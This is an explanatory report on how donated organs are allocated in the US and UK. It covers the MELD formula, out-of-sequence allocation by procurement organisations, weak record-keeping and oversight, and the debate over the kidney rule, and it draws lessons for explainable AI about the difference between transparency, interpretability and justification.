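# Disputes over transparent organ allocation algorithms and what they imply for explainable AI

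## How donated organs are matched to patients

Organ allocation is the process of deciding which waiting patient receives each donated organ. Far more people need organs than donors can supply, so every transplant system needs a way to choose. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany use published rules that rank the waiting patients for each organ using medical facts about them and the donor. Anyone can read these rules, and a patient with a calculator can work through many of them. Doctors, patients and politicians have still fought over them. Their disputes are relevant to explainable AI, the effort to give people an understandable account of what automated systems do, because people already had such an account of the allocation rules.

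The US national waiting list for organs has 109,817 people on it, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees transplantation. Twelve people die each day waiting, or roughly 4,400 a year. Surgeons performed a record 49,064 transplants in 2025, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). Living donors, most of whom give a kidney, numbered 7,237 that year, and deceased donors supplied the other organs. Most of the shortage is in kidneys. More than 90,000 people were waiting for one, and surgeons performed 27,573 kidney transplants in the year.

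A single-day count understates how many people are on a waiting list over a year. Hart, Schladt and Snyder report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that 167,230 people were on a list at some point during 2024, including 70,600 who joined that year. This figure still leaves out patients whom no hospital listed, and Hart and her co-authors acknowledge that current data give only a limited view of the unmet need.

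### Who does what in the United States

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) keeps the national waiting list and writes allocation policy. Congress created it in 1984 as a public-private partnership, and its members include the transplant hospitals. Volunteer committees of professionals, patients and donor families draft the rules, and the OPTN's board approves them. HRSA oversees the network and awards the contracts to run it. For most of the OPTN's history, a single nonprofit contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), did nearly all of this work. HRSA has since split the work among several companies and separated the board from the contractor. UNOS still operates the matching computer under a contract HRSA awarded in December 2025, as HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports.

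Organ procurement organizations (OPOs) are nonprofits, each with its own territory, that identify potential donors, speak to families, recover organs and offer them to transplant hospitals. There were 55 OPOs in November 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Organ Transplantation* (2026). The hospitals assess patients, add them to the waiting list, accept or decline the offers and perform the transplants.

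The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) analyses data after organs have been placed and publishes the results, including how long patients wait at each hospital and how many survive. It has no part in placing individual organs. A research institute in Minneapolis runs it under contract, and HRSA's *Update on the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR)* (2026) reports that people in the field value it largely for its independence from the OPTN's operations.

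### The path of one liver

A patient's path to a transplant starts at a transplant hospital, often long before there is a donor. The hospital's team decides whether a transplant is the right treatment and whether to accept the patient. Hospitals apply different criteria, so a patient turned away by one may get a transplant at another, and some patients register at two. To register a patient, the hospital enters the patient's blood type, test results and location into the OPTN's system and pays a fee, which HRSA (2026) approved at $1,268 per patient from October 2026.

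It also enters the kinds of organ it would accept for that patient. For a liver patient, the surgeon must state an acceptable range of donor weight, and may add whether the patient would accept part of a liver or a liver from a donor with hepatitis C. The computer leaves the patient out of the ranking for any liver that doesn't fit these settings.

On the donor's side, a hospital notifies the local OPO when a patient meets certain clinical conditions. Hospitals make more than a million of these referrals a year, according to HRSA's *Transplant Data Services*, but the whole country had only 16,989 deceased donors in 2024. OPO staff check whether the patient is medically suitable and confirm authorization from a donor register or the family. They then arrange tests to find out which organs surgeons could transplant, and enter the donor's blood type, body size and hospital into the same system.

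The computer now produces a match run, the ranked list of compatible patients for this one liver. UNOS's *Is it really a list?* describes the waiting list as less like a queue than a pool, from which the software draws a new order each time an organ becomes available. A patient near the top for one liver can be absent from the list for the next. Under the OPTN policy text that took effect on 31 October 2024, the system first removes everyone who could not take the organ because of size or blood type, then ranks the rest by the rule for that organ. For livers, the order depends mainly on distance and on MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), a score from routine blood tests that estimates how close a patient is to death. Children under 12 have a separate score. *Organ allocation* (2025), from LifeSource, the OPO for the upper Midwest, mentions lists of thousands of candidates for one donor.

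The OPO must offer the liver to patients in the order of the match run, though some OPOs have departed from that order often enough for HRSA to set up a working group on "allocation out of sequence". The offer goes to the patient's hospital, which has one hour to review the donor's information and enter a refusal or a "provisional yes". Once the OPO has supplied the full donor record, the hospital of the first-ranked patient has an hour to give a final answer. If it refuses, the offer passes down the list, and each hospital that entered a provisional yes has 30 minutes to decide after learning that its patient is now first. If a hospital misses its deadline, the OPO may move on. OPOs can also arrange backup offers in case an acceptance falls through.

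The surgeon or physician looking after the patient makes the final decision on whether to accept an organ. A surgeon may decline because the liver is too fatty, because the patient currently has an infection, or because a better organ seems likely to become available soon. If the hospital releases an organ it had accepted, it must give the OPTN a reason. HHS's *OPTN final rule*, the federal regulation behind the system, protects this freedom and is expressly not intended to interfere with the medical discretion of professionals and patients.

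The allocation rule determines who gets the first offer, but that patient often doesn't get the organ. Some hospitals turn down organs that others use routinely. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) quotes Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, on a large study that found "about a 16-fold variation" between hospitals in how quickly kidney patients get a transplant. Husain attributes part of this variation to surgeons' differing experience with organs from older or sicker donors. Two patients with the same score at different hospitals can therefore have very different prospects, and they could not learn this from the formula.

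Organs must be matched quickly because they survive only a limited time outside the body. HRSA estimates four to six hours for a heart or a pair of lungs, 12 to 15 for a liver, and 36 to 48 for many kidneys. OPOs can save time by making offers before surgeons recover the organ, but a hospital may still refuse a liver that is already on ice. Eight refusals in a row, each taking the permitted half hour, would use up four hours, which a liver might survive but a heart probably would not. If the accepting hospital finds that it cannot use the organ, it must release it so that the OPO can offer it to others. Otherwise, the surgeon and a second professional check the donor's identity, the blood types and the patient's identity in the operating room before the transplant.

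### The United Kingdom

In the UK one public body, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), handles most of the tasks that the OPTN and the OPOs divide between them. Its liver rule matters most for this report. Until 2018 the UK matched livers to patients by region. Under the replacement, described in NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a central office offers each liver from a deceased donor to adults across the country. The ranking uses a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), which compares donor and patient characteristics to find the person who would gain most from that liver. The UK system is much smaller than the American one. NHSBT's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) reports 1,429 deceased donors and 4,602 transplants in the year to March 2026, with 8,280 people on the active list at the end of that year, up from 6,260 four years earlier. The active list excludes patients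 who are temporarily unfit for surgery, whom the American waiting list includes, so the two national totals are not strictly comparable.

### What every rule has to trade off

Any allocation rule has to balance five competing aims. Urgency favours the patient who will die soonest without a transplant, and expected benefit favours the patient who is expected to gain the most years of life from one. Waiting time favours the patient who has been listed longest. Equal access means that a patient's chances should not depend on factors such as wealth, address or an unusual immune system. Efficient placement means transplanting the organ before it deteriorates.

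An invented case shows how the first three come apart. One liver is available, and three adults at equally distant hospitals could take it.

| Patient | Expected survival without a transplant | Expected survival with this liver | Gain | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1 month | 4 years | just under 4 years | 3 weeks |
| Baker | 1 year | 15 years | 14 years | 5 months |
| Cole | 3 years | 12 years | 9 years | 2 years |

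Adams comes first on urgency, Baker on benefit and Cole on waiting time. Real rules also differ in which of these they prioritise. Ranking by MELD, as the United States does, would tend to favour Adams. Ranking by expected gain, which the UK adopted in 2018, would favour Baker. Cole would do best under something like the American kidney rule, since UNOS's *How we match organs* lists waiting time first among the kidney factors.

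There is a reasonable argument for choosing each patient. Adams has no other chance, whereas Baker and Cole may live long enough to receive another offer. But the liver would add ten more years of life if it went to Baker, and because livers are always scarce, giving Baker a later one would mean that another patient goes without. Choosing Cole relies on a registration date, which avoids the errors of a survival estimate. But a rule based on waiting time also favors people who reached a specialist early, who are not always the sickest or worst served.

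The remaining two aims complicate the order further. Some patients have antibodies that would attack tissue from most donors. The OPTN measures this as the percentage of donors a patient would have to refuse, so a patient at 95 percent can take an organ from only one donor in twenty. Such patients would otherwise wait far longer than others through no fault of their own, so the kidney and lung rules give them extra priority. OPTN policy also forbids race, sex, religion, financial status or citizenship from influencing allocation.

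To reduce waste, efficient placement, by contrast, often favours nearby patients and hospitals that are likely to accept the organ. Hart and colleagues report that 29.3% of the kidneys recovered in 2024 were never transplanted, up from 18.2% in 2013. Some kidneys are unfit for use, so slow placement cannot be the whole reason, but a rule that requires a doubtful kidney to be offered to hundreds of patients in turn makes the problem worse.

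The federal regulation does not settle how to rank these aims. Under it, policies should make the most effective use of organs, "especially" by making them available to the most urgent patients whenever feasible. This wording implies that giving organs to the most urgent patients is usually also the most effective use of them, but in the invented case it is not. Statisticians can improve the survival estimates in the table, which would be well worth doing, but data cannot establish which column to sort by.

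### Formulas that anyone can read

Most allocation rules are fixed formulas. The US lung rule adds points for several goals into a Composite Allocation Score (CAS) between 0 and 100. Other rules sort patients into classes by medical status and distance, then order them within each class. Some of the numbers in these formulas come from regression, a statistical method that fits an equation to the records of past patients. For MELD, researchers estimated how strongly each blood test was associated with death and used those estimates as the weights in the score. The TBS also uses regression models to predict survival. Once a formula is in force, the same inputs always give the same score, and a doctor can see why one patient outranks another by comparing the two calculations line by line.

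A transparent allocation formula is very different from a black box, a system whose workings people cannot follow even with full access to it. A large neural network may contain billions of adjustable numbers, and its own developers can struggle to say why it produced a particular answer. Much of the work on explainable AI tries to explain such answers. In organ allocation, the formula, at least, needs little such explanation, which makes it a useful test of what openness can achieve by itself. If people object to a rule they can read and recalculate, their reason cannot be that the model is opaque.

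Complaints alone prove little in this test, because some patients will always miss out when there are too few organs. It matters more what people complain about and whether seeing the formula helped to settle the complaint. The formula is also only one part of how a liver is allocated. Who gets a transplant also depends on whether a hospital lists a patient, which donors it is set to accept, and whether a surgeon refuses an offered organ, and none of these appears in the published score.

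## What is public about an allocation rule and what is hidden

When people argue over whether organ allocation is transparent, they often have different things in mind. The word can mean that:

- the formula is public, so anyone can look up how the system ranks patients;
- the reasons for the formula are public, including why it has these factors and weights;
- a patient can compute their own result;
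- a patient learns what happened in their own case, such as which organs a surgeon turned down for them;
- outsiders can check whether hospitals and OPOs followed the rule.

The OPTN publishes the US liver formula and the reasons for it, and a patient with recent blood tests can compute a score in a few minutes. Patients find out far less about their own cases than about the formula. Outsiders have had trouble finding out even how often OPOs follow the list.

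### Calculating a MELD score

The OPTN's board adopted the latest version of MELD, called MELD 3.0, in June 2022. The OPTN's list of policy changes dates it to 13 July 2023. For adults, the formula in the OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022) is:

```
MELD = 1.33 (if female)
     + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin)
     + 0.82 × (137 − sodium)
     − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin)
     + 9.09 × ln(INR)
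     + 11.14 × ln(creatinine)
     + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin)
     − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine)
     + 6
```

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, which any scientific calculator can compute. Bilirubin is a waste pigment that a failing liver does not clear, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises as the kidneys fail. Sodium tends to fall as liver disease advances, as does albumin, a protein the liver makes.

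Suppose a man has bilirubin of 3 mg/dL, an INR of 1.8, creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, sodium of 132 mmol/L and albumin of 3.0 g/dL.

| Term | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin | 4.56 × ln 3 | 5.01 |
| Sodium | 0.82 × 5 | 4.10 |
| Sodium combined with bilirubin | −0.24 × 5 × ln 3 | −1.32 |
| INR | 9.09 × ln 1.8 | 5.34 |
| Creatinine | 11.14 × ln 1.5 | 4.52 |
| Albumin | 1.85 × 0.5 | 0.93 |
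| Albumin combined with creatinine | −1.83 × 0.5 × ln 1.5 | −0.37 |
| Constant | | 6.00 |
| Total | | 24.2 |

MELD 3.0 gives a woman 1.33 points more than a man with the same results. The OPTN added this term to address a disparity between men and women in liver allocation. Scores are rounded to the nearest whole number, so for one set of results a man scores 24 and a woman, whose unrounded score is 25.5, scores 26. Under the formula that MELD 3.0 replaced, both would have scored 24.

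The policy also counts bilirubin, INR and creatinine values below 1 as 1, and creatinine above 3.0 as 3.0. It limits sodium to between 125 and 137, albumin to between 1.5 and 3.5, and the final score to between 6 and 40. If a patient has had dialysis at least twice in the week before the creatinine test, the policy sets creatinine to 3.0 regardless of the result.

The man can use these rules to work out how a change in his health would affect his score. If his creatinine rose to 2.0 and nothing else changed, he would score 27. Two dialysis sessions in a week would raise his score to 31.

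The reasons for the formula are almost as easy to find. In its notice, the OPTN says the score reflects a patient's chance of dying on the waiting list within 90 days, and cites research that found the older version had become worse at predicting it. The OPTN took public comments for eight weeks in early 2022 and tested the new score in a simulation of liver allocation. It also explained to patients, in plain language, what each blood test measures.

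MELD is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow directly how it works. The table also explains one result, the man's score of 24, and shows that his clotting added slightly more to it than his kidneys did. A justification, by contrast, must give reasons why a rule or result is right or acceptable. Someone who wants to justify ranking patients by MELD must argue that those most likely to die within 90 days should come first, and the arithmetic doesn't help with that argument.

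Transparency depends on who has access to a system, not on whether they can understand it. A large neural network would be transparent but not interpretable if its developer published all its parameters. A rule can also be easy to understand but hidden from the public. In a New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), three former employees of South Carolina's organ procurement organization (OPO) said executives had made a spreadsheet of preferred doctors' phone numbers for staff who were too busy to work through the match run. Anyone could have understood that rule, but the OPO had not published it. Its chief executive said staff used the spreadsheet only to save organs at risk of going to waste.

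### What patients cannot find out

The man can't work out his rank from his score of 24, because he can't look up who else could take a particular liver, how sick they are or how far their hospitals are from the donor. Some of those patients also have exceptions, which give them more priority than their blood tests alone would. Most exception scores depend on a median MELD score for transplants, which the OPTN sets separately for each donor hospital (OPTN, *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25*, 2026). A patient with an exception could therefore be ahead of him for a liver from one city and behind him for a liver from another, even if neither patient's health changes.

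The patient would also have to ask which donors his surgeon has ruled out in advance, such as anyone aged 40 or over. *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) gives this example in its account of a patient who eventually found out what was holding up her transplant.

Katherine Screws lost her small intestine after a car crash in May 2022. Her hospital predicted a transplant in about six months. More than two years later, she and her family wrote to organ procurement organizations (OPOs) around the country, asking them to check that their matching programs were searching properly for intestines. Lisa Stocks, a nurse at the California OPO OneLegacy, checked the records and found that OneLegacy had made nine offers for Screws in 2024. Her transplant team had declined all nine, some because of technical preferences about how surgeons retrieve the organ.

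Stocks then showed Screws how to compare hospitals in the SRTR's public database. Screws registered at a second hospital, in Washington, and had a new intestine within weeks. She could have used the database earlier, but she had no reason to look at it until she knew that her own hospital was refusing offers. She found this out because a nurse at an OPO took an interest in her letter, which other patients can hardly count on.

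Refusals are also common for kidneys. Neergaard cites a 2025 study of kidney patients who died on the waiting list, whose teams had declined a median of 25 kidneys that other patients later received. The surgeons may have been right, because a kidney that suits one patient may be a poor choice for another. But some surgeon judged each of those kidneys good enough to use, and a patient who had known about even a few of the refusals could have asked why or registered at another transplant center.

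Patients may not be told even basic facts about their registration. In September 2025 the OPTN committee that monitors members' compliance was still discussing a proposal to require that patients be notified when their waiting-list status changes (OPTN, 2025). Hospitals could not usefully report everything, because a rank may be out of date within hours and a daily account of near misses might distress patients without helping them. A periodic list of declined offers, with reasons, would avoid most of these problems.

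### How OPOs skip patients

A patient can also lose an offer before any surgeon has considered it, through allocation out of sequence (AOOS). The OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* defines this as offering, accepting or transplanting an organ in a way that departs from the match run and is inconsistent with OPTN policy. Usually an OPO stops working down the list and places the organ with a hospital of its choice.

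Allocation out of sequence used to be rare. Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, puts it at about 1 percent in 2019 and about 18 percent in 2024. The Times analysed more than 500,000 transplants going back to 2004 and found a rate of nearly 20 percent for 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* (2025) reports 19 percent of transplants from deceased donors, or almost 8,000 of that year's 41,115. The estimates differ a little, and the OPTN had no agreed definition for analysts to use until June 2025.

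Most skipping happens through what the Times calls an open offer, in which the OPO picks a hospital and lets it give the organ to any of its patients. At least 16 hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients to call when such an offer came. UVA Health, whose list the paper obtained, said the patients on it had agreed to accept lower-quality organs. Doctors elsewhere mentioned patients who lived nearby, had fewer complications or were too old to wait their turn.

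Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan, had waited nearly a decade for a kidney because his antibodies would attack almost any organ. In April 2024, a donor in Texas was an excellent match. A hospital in Illinois had first claim on the kidney for a patient who needed several organs, and Marcus was next, at the top of the regular list. The Illinois operation fell through after the kidney had arrived. LifeGift, the Texas organ procurement organization, was then supposed to offer the kidney to Marcus. Instead, it made an open offer to the Illinois hospital, which gave the kidney to a man 3,557 places further down the list who had been waiting less than six months.

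By then the kidney had been outside the donor's body for ten hours, well within the time a kidney remains usable. LifeGift's chief executive said the OPO had acted in good faith and blamed the system. Marcus's doctor had been trying to secure the kidney and found out within hours that it had gone to someone else. Marcus's mother learned the full story from reporters months later.

Few skipped patients have a doctor who follows a particular organ so closely. Corey Field, a grocer in Minnesota, was tenth on the list for a liver when an OPO passed over him in 2023. He died two months later, and his wife learned from the Times that he had been skipped. The Times counted more than 1,200 people over five years who died after an OPO had skipped them near the top of a list, though some of their doctors would no doubt have refused the organ anyway.

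### Problems with the records

Outsiders can measure AOOS only through the codes that OPOs enter. For each patient who gets no offer, the OPO records a bypass code that gives the reason. Some codes plainly indicate that the OPO left the sequence, such as 863, "offer not made due to expedited placement attempt". Others are catch-alls. The most important of these is 799, "other, specify", which is followed by free text.

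*Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* searched the match runs for every US deceased-donor kidney transplant between 2021 and 2023 for "other" codes whose free text clearly described out-of-sequence allocation. It found 122 such transplants in 2021 and 430 in 2023, when they made up 12 percent of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants. An analyst who relied on the explicit codes alone would have missed all of them. Five organ procurement organizations (OPOs) were responsible for 66 percent of the 2023 cases. The miscoded kidneys were also slightly better than the openly coded ones, with a median Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) of 51 percent against 55 percent. A lower KDPI predicts a longer-lasting kidney.

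Innocent uses of code 799 can also be mistaken for improper ones, since OPOs sometimes have good reasons to enter it, as the OPTN has pointed out. For instance, an OPO that generates a second match run for the same organ may enter the code for patients whose hospitals have already refused it. Someone has to read the free text to tell the cases apart.

Some departures leave even less of a trace. OPOs have 30 days to complete the record of a match run, so the system has no reliable timestamps for when they decided to skip someone. At the OPTN (2025) kidney committee's August 2025 meeting, the vice chair noted that an OPO might phone a hospital with an out-of-sequence offer that the system would not capture. Current or former employees at 14 OPOs had described much the same to the Times. Several said they logged an open offer only if it succeeded, which would make the practice look more effective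 than it was. Others said they always entered "time constraints" as the reason, whether or not that was true.

In December 2025 HRSA (2025) told the OPTN's president about a further problem. Mid-America Transplant, a Missouri OPO, had described what happens when a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then decides to give it to a backup patient. The OPO typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no" in the system. (The OPO also called this an "open offer", though here the hospital switches patients.) HRSA's staff checked the raw data and found other answers that had changed in odd ways, including from "no" to "yes". The final record, which researchers and regulators use to judge whether OPOs follow the rule, keeps only the latest answer. These findings were preliminary, but HRSA was concerned that the record does not reliably represent what happened, and it asked the OPTN to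 review the record-keeping.

Internal oversight was also weak. According to the Times, the OPTN's review committee took no action in more than 99.5 percent of the skipping cases it examined, usually on the ground that the organ had been at risk of going to waste. Seth Karp, a Vanderbilt University surgeon and former member of the committee, called the oversight "almost nonexistent" and noted that the members are mostly transplant doctors and OPO officials. Richard Formica, then the OPTN's president, replied that the members were volunteers doing their best and that an OPO's motives are hard to establish from the file.

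### Does skipping patients save organs?

OPOs say they skip patients to save organs. AOPO, the association that represents most OPOs, calls the practice "rescue pathway allocation". In its account, federal regulations require OPOs to pursue every chance to recover an organ, while hospitals have reasons to avoid medically complicated ones. An organ from an older or sicker donor then deteriorates as one hospital after another declines it. Offering it directly to a hospital likely to accept it may be the only way to use it. Dorrie Dils, AOPO's president, admitted to the Times that this departs from the list patients believe in, but said it "speaks to the desperation" of OPOs to get the organ transplanted.

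The incentives in this account are real. The government planned to start removing the lowest-graded OPOs in 2026, and the grades depend partly on how many organs are transplanted. Hospitals are judged on the share of their patients who survive a year after surgery, so a risky kidney can count against them. The OPTN's operations committee sided with the OPOs on this point and described AOOS as an attempt to reduce waste in a system poorly equipped for today's donors. It cited research by Joel Adler and colleagues, who found that OPOs with more AOOS also handled more low-quality kidneys. One would expect this pattern if OPOs were using AOOS to place kidneys that might otherwise be discarded.

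But OPOs also bypass the list for good organs. The Times found that 37 percent of the kidneys allocated outside the normal process in 2024 had above-average scores. Several OPOs had set short deadlines for abandoning the list. Mid-America Transplant began requiring open offers once a kidney had been out of the body for 12 hours, then cut the limit to eight and later to six, although the average kidney transplant takes place after 20 hours. Its chief executive defended the policy by pointing to newer rules that require OPOs to offer organs nationwide. OPOs also have a financial reason to place organs quickly, since they receive a set fee for each one and faster placement saves staff costs.

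The most informative test compares two kidneys from one donor. In *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, Yu (2026) discusses a study she carried out with colleagues on 8,544 donors, each with at least one kidney that an OPO had placed out of sequence. For about half of these donors, the OPO had placed the other kidney in sequence. Because both kidneys came from the same donor, donor quality, including age and medical history, can't easily explain why the OPO followed the list for only one.

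In these split cases, OPOs also left the list much sooner, with the median position at which they first left it falling from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024. The investigators take this to mean that OPOs were abandoning the list almost at once, long before anyone could call the kidney hard to place. That is a little strong, because OPOs had still made offers to a fair number of hospitals before leaving the list, a median of ten in 2024 compared with 14 in 2020.

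The second kidney, placed out of sequence, went to a different hospital from the first 85.7 percent of the time. This is harder to explain as a rescue, since an OPO in a hurry might be expected to use the hospital that had just accepted the first kidney. The out-of-sequence kidneys travelled a median of 171 nautical miles, against 99 for their partners, and spent longer on ice. Patients who received them were more often privately insured (29.1 against 23.0 percent) and more often had the transplant before ever starting dialysis (17.1 against 10.2 percent). Yu and her colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how long the patients or the kidneys survived.

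This is good evidence that OPOs often skip patients when the donor's condition does not require it. It can't show whether skipping reduces waste, because both kidneys in the split pairs reached a patient. Answering that question requires data on discards. The OPTN notes on its AOOS web page that organ non-use has risen along with AOOS. This is true, but it is weak evidence that skipping fails to save organs. OPOs have been recovering more organs from older and sicker donors since 2020, which would increase both non-use and AOOS even if skipping patients did save some organs.

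Comparing OPOs with one another is more convincing. If the practice rescued many kidneys, discards should have fallen most, or risen least, at the OPOs that adopted it fastest. A study by Sumit Mohan and colleagues, quoted in *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan* (Lynch, 2025), found no association between an OPO's increase in AOOS from 2020 to 2023 and the change in its discards. But donor quality may have fallen fastest at the OPOs that used AOOS most, which could have hidden a benefit. Unlogged open offers also complicate the comparison, because nobody can count the ones that failed.

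Little evidence supports the claim that AOOS, as OPOs have practised it, reduces waste overall, though it has probably saved some individual organs. Researchers have studied livers less. ConsultantLive (2025) describes an analysis of out-of-sequence liver transplants that listed the effect on organ use as a question for future work. Adler, who also worked on the paired-kidney study, said there is "very little debate" that the system needs some kind of rescue pathway. He thinks the hard part is deciding how to implement it, monitor it and keep it flexible. Yu thinks future policy should at least consider a standard threshold, a required justification and an oversight mechanism.

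### The federal response

Federal regulators had known since 2022 that OPOs were skipping more patients, according to meeting notes obtained by the Times. HRSA raised the matter with the OPTN in August 2024 and issued a formal directive on 21 February 2025, after the Times had sent HRSA a summary of its findings. The directive ordered the OPTN to define what counts as an offer, prohibit "batched" offers, revise the codes, plan how to bring its members into compliance, and publish how often patients lose access to organs because of AOOS.

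A clause in the federal transplant regulation permits departures from the ranking to prevent waste. HHS reads this clause as applying only to transplant hospitals, which may need to find another patient when the intended one cannot use the organ. Under this reading, an organ procurement organization (OPO) has no authority to depart from the list, even for good reasons.

In its response plan, the OPTN suggested reviewing an OPO when its use of code 799 exceeded a set threshold. Lynch, who heads HRSA's transplant branch, rejected this in July 2025, writing that there should be "no acceptable threshold for non-compliance". In the same memo he acknowledged there were too many cases to review one by one, and had the committee look for patterns at each OPO instead. The OPTN paused the local variances that some OPOs had been using for expedited placement, and HRSA told it to hold off on new expedited-placement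 policies until it could show how they would work amid such widespread non-compliance. HRSA also had the OPTN remove from the plan an ethics paper on AOOS, which the OPTN had finished and then held back from public comment in January.

A public dashboard followed on 27 August 2025. According to HHS, it shows potential out-of-sequence allocation by organization and period, and its first figures put the rate for June 2025 at 15.2 percent. HRSA also produces monthly compliance reports on all 55 OPOs but keeps them internal, saying that small numbers could identify patients. The only one it has published is the *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, which describes an invented OPO. The national medians printed beside the invented figures are 15.5 percent for all organs and 18.5 percent for kidneys, for the year to November 2025. The underlying data exclude organs that no hospital accepted,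 so even the full reports could not show whether out-of-sequence allocation prevents waste.

HRSA reported that by January 2026 a working group had drafted a definition of an offer, an expedited pathway for hard-to-place kidneys and a compliance framework. The definition requires electronic documentation, which should bring telephone offers into the record. The pathway would replace each OPO's private judgement with a published test. An earlier draft from the OPTN (2025) kidney committee included six hours on ice among its criteria, the same limit that employees at Mid-America Transplant had thought too short. A common limit would at least let patients and researchers see when an OPO may depart from the normal order and debate whether six hours is right.

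In April 2026 the working group told the OPTN's board that early data indicated a fall in allocation out of sequence (AOOS) since 2025, though the OPTN (2026) summary gives no number. Some of the proposals were still in development, and others had been paused for review. The board also made an emergency change to the weights in the lung score, partly to make lungs easier to place in compliance with policy. At HRSA's town halls that spring, officials said broader policy work would resume once the agency had awarded a contract for committee support.

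The committee responsible for compliance has met only in closed session since November 2025, and its meeting summaries are no longer public. Researchers can now follow the rate of AOOS on the dashboard, but they can't see what the committee does about the OPOs with the highest rates. None of the three drafts, as described by HRSA and the OPTN, would require anyone to tell patients that an OPO had skipped them.

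## Public participation in writing the US kidney rule

The rule that ranks US kidney patients took its present form in late 2014, after ten years of hearings, forums and abandoned drafts. In *Voices in the Code*, David Robinson, a legal scholar who worked for years with civil rights groups on software, presents this process as a rare case of a community writing a life-and-death algorithm in a relatively inclusive and accountable way. If taking part in writing a rule makes people accept it, this case should show that effect.

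Before 2014, an adult's place in line for a kidney depended mostly on waiting time. The early rule had favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. As anti-rejection drugs improved, close matches mattered less, and the OPTN removed points for them in 1995 and 2003, which left waiting time as the main factor by default.

Waiting time counted only from when a hospital registered the patient, regardless of time already spent on dialysis. The rule also took little account of how long a kidney was likely to work or its recipient to live. Some young patients received old kidneys, outlived them and returned to the waiting list, while other patients received long-lasting kidneys and died with them still working. By the time of the OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), death with a working transplant had become the most common cause of graft failure. Many people still thought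 a queue was fair, but John Friedewald, who later chaired the OPTN's kidney committee, told The Hospitalist that "first come, first served" was "a complete fallacy", because some people would die before they reached the front.

### Ranking patients by years of life gained

In 2004 the OPTN's board told the committee to study a rule based on benefit. The committee first proposed life years from transplant (LYFT), a patient's estimated median survival with the available kidney minus their estimated median survival on dialysis. The OPTN's example is a 55-year-old with diabetes who could expect 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 without, a gain of 3.6. The full calculation used 17 facts about the patient and donor, and counted each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year because patients report a poorer quality of life on it.

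The rule was attractive because kidneys are scarce and a year of life is worth as much to one patient as to another, so it should produce as many years as possible. But the calculation also required choices that data could not settle. The committee tried counting survival over periods from 10 to 30 years and found that short periods favoured patients who were doing badly on dialysis, while long ones favoured patients with more life ahead of them. It decided against any cut-off, which helped younger patients.

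In February 2007 several hundred people met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss the plan. They included surgeons, nurses, social workers, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors. *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023) transcribes a panel discussion at which Robinson described the meeting. The SRTR had prepared a chart showing that, under the plan, the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7 to 23 percent, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

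The lunchtime speaker was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. He ran marathons, had looked after himself for decades and was now close to needing dialysis. He argued that the plan would penalise him for keeping his kidneys working so long, since he would have had a much better chance of a transplant had they failed when he was young. A defender of LYFT could reply that Grawe had already enjoyed decades that a patient of 25 had not. That is a reasonable argument for favouring the young, but it is about fairness between lives and would hold even if favouring them saved no extra years.

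The committee changed the plan. Patients had told it that they needed some way to move up over time, and that without one people with low LYFT scores might lose hope and even stop dialysis. The 2008 version therefore mixed LYFT with years on dialysis:

```
Score = LYFT × 0.8 × (1 − DPI)
      + years on dialysis × (0.8 × DPI + 0.2)
      + 4 × CPRA / 100
```

The donor profile index (DPI) ran from 0 for the longest-lasting kidneys to 1 for the shortest-lasting. CPRA is the percentage of donors whose tissue a patient's antibodies rule out. For kidneys with a DPI of 0, LYFT had a weight of 0.8 and dialysis time 0.2, while for those with a DPI of 1, only dialysis time and the points for CPRA counted. The committee counted dialysis time for every kidney because it feared that patients with high LYFT scores would otherwise stop looking for a living donor.

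In simulations, the mixed score cut the share of kidneys going to people aged 50 or over from 50 to 38 percent. Recipients would live 10,268 more years in total after their transplants, but much of this gain came from choosing people who would also have lived longer on dialysis. The gain in years lived beyond what recipients could expect on dialysis, which is what LYFT measures, was 3,402.

Robinson says that maximising benefit would also have favoured whiter and wealthier patients, who tend to have fewer other illnesses. In the simulation of the mixed score, however, the share of kidneys going to Black patients rose from 32.5 to 37.7 percent. His claim could still be right, because the mixed score also counted dialysis from its first day, which helps people who reached the list late. But the version the public debated in 2008 was better for racial equity than his summary suggests, and the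 committee gave the increase as one of its main reasons for choosing it.

### Age matching and the compromise

Objections to the 2008 version were mostly practical. The balance between LYFT and dialysis time changed with every donor, so a patient could be near the top for one kidney and far down for the next. Hospitals said that with rankings changing this way, they couldn't keep medical tests up to date for everyone on their lists. Surgeons had no clear agreement on LYFT either, according to *Moving kidney allocation forward*, in which Freeman, Matas and colleagues gave the view of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons.

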